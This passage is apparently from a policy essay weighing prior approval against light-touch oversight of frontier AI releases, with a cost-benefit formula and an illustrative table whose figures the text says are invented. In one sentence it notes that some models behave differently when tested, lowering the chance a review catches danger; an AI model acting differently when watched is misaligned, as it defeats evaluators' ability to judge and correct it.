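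Delegating safety certification to aircraft manufacturers had worked well for a long time before the Boeing 737 MAX, and American airlines went nearly 16 years, from 2009 to 2025, without a major fatal crash. Engineers understood most of what they were certifying. The MAX failed in a part of its design that was new, and the people who understood that part worked for Boeing. Nearly every frontier AI model is also new, and the people who understand it work for the company that built it.

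### Harms that nobody can repair

Light-touch oversight relies heavily on correcting mistakes afterwards, but nobody can recall a pathogen that has spread or model weights that thousands of people have copied. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) therefore argues that a federal law should require reasonable safeguards and forbid the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under a law that requires only disclosure, a company can announce such a risk and release the model anyway.

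Lawsuits also deter less when the damage could exceed what the company owns. A company worth $50 billion that causes a $500 billion disaster can pay at most a tenth of the cost, so its owners have a financial reason to treat the risk as if it were a tenth as large. Compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount that insurers will cover. In 1957, Congress required nuclear power operators to carry insurance and capped what they would owe after an accident. The industry's shared fund is now about $16 billion, and operators also need a licence.

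Opponents of prior approval can fairly reply that delay also causes irreversible harm. A patient who dies while a useful medical model waits for approval cannot be compensated. Nor does an approval system protect anyone from a model already published in another country. Almost any new technology could conceivably lead to a catastrophe, so a rule that forbids every irreversible risk would block almost all new technology.

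The risk of irreversible harm justifies a stricter rule when officials can describe how the harm would happen and can prevent it through their decision. Publishing the weights of a model that gives real help with biological weapons probably meets both conditions.

### When a review is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows where the two sides disagree. Let *p* be the chance that a release is dangerous and *d* the chance that the review catches it if so. *L* is the net loss avoided by stopping a dangerous release. The review has a chance *f* of blocking a safe release worth *B*, and it costs *c* in delay. It pays when:

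*p* × *d* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *c*

The left side is the harm a review prevents on average, and the right side is its cost in wrongly blocked models and lost time. The numbers below are invented for illustration, starting with *p* = 1%, *d* = 50%, *L* = $500 billion, *f* = 5%, *B* = $20 billion and *c* = $1 billion.

| Case | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
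| Starting numbers | 0.01 × 0.5 × 500 = $2.5 billion | 0.99 × 0.05 × 20 + 1 = $1.99 billion | Gains $0.51 billion |
| Half the danger (*p* = 0.5%) | $1.25 billion | $1.995 billion | Loses about $0.75 billion |
| Half the danger and a faster review (*c* = $0.2 billion) | $1.25 billion | $1.195 billion | Gains about $0.06 billion |
| Starting numbers, but voluntary tests already catch 30% of dangerous models | 0.01 × 0.2 × 500 = $1 billion | $1.99 billion | Loses $0.99 billion |

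With the other starting numbers unchanged, a review is worthwhile only if the chance of danger, *p*, is above about 0.8%, so halving *p* from 1% to 0.5% reverses the conclusion. Nobody can tell those two risks apart for a new model. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument equally undermines confident arguments for a licence and confidence that the danger is small enough to ignore.

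Defenders of voluntary testing should use the last row of the table. If companies already let CAISI test their models and act on the results, a compulsory review deserves credit only for stopping dangerous models that voluntary testing would not have stopped, here 20% instead of 50%. Voluntary testing would also cause some of the delay, so the loss would be smaller than the table shows. The comparison also assumes that companies will keep cooperating when a test threatens an important launch.

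People dispute most of the other numbers as well. Some models behave differently when tested, so *d* may be well below 50%. *L* could be a few billion dollars for a bad cyberattack or have no sensible limit for a disaster that ends civilisation. If *L* is unlimited, almost any review would be worthwhile, however slow. *L* is smaller if a rival will publish an equally dangerous model three months later, because the review then only postpones the harm. Companies can estimate *B* and *c* from expected sales, but this leaves out much of the benefit to users and counts some money as lost when customers would spend it on a competing model.

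Officials have more control over *f* and *c*. They can hire more reviewers, as the FDA did after 1992, and publish the standard so that companies prepare properly. They can also review only models whose early tests show a worrying ability, which raises the average *p* of the models they see. Better incident reports would also help officials estimate *p*, but a law like SB 53 would have to cover near misses and break-ins during tests, which are much more common than catastrophes and so provide evidence sooner.
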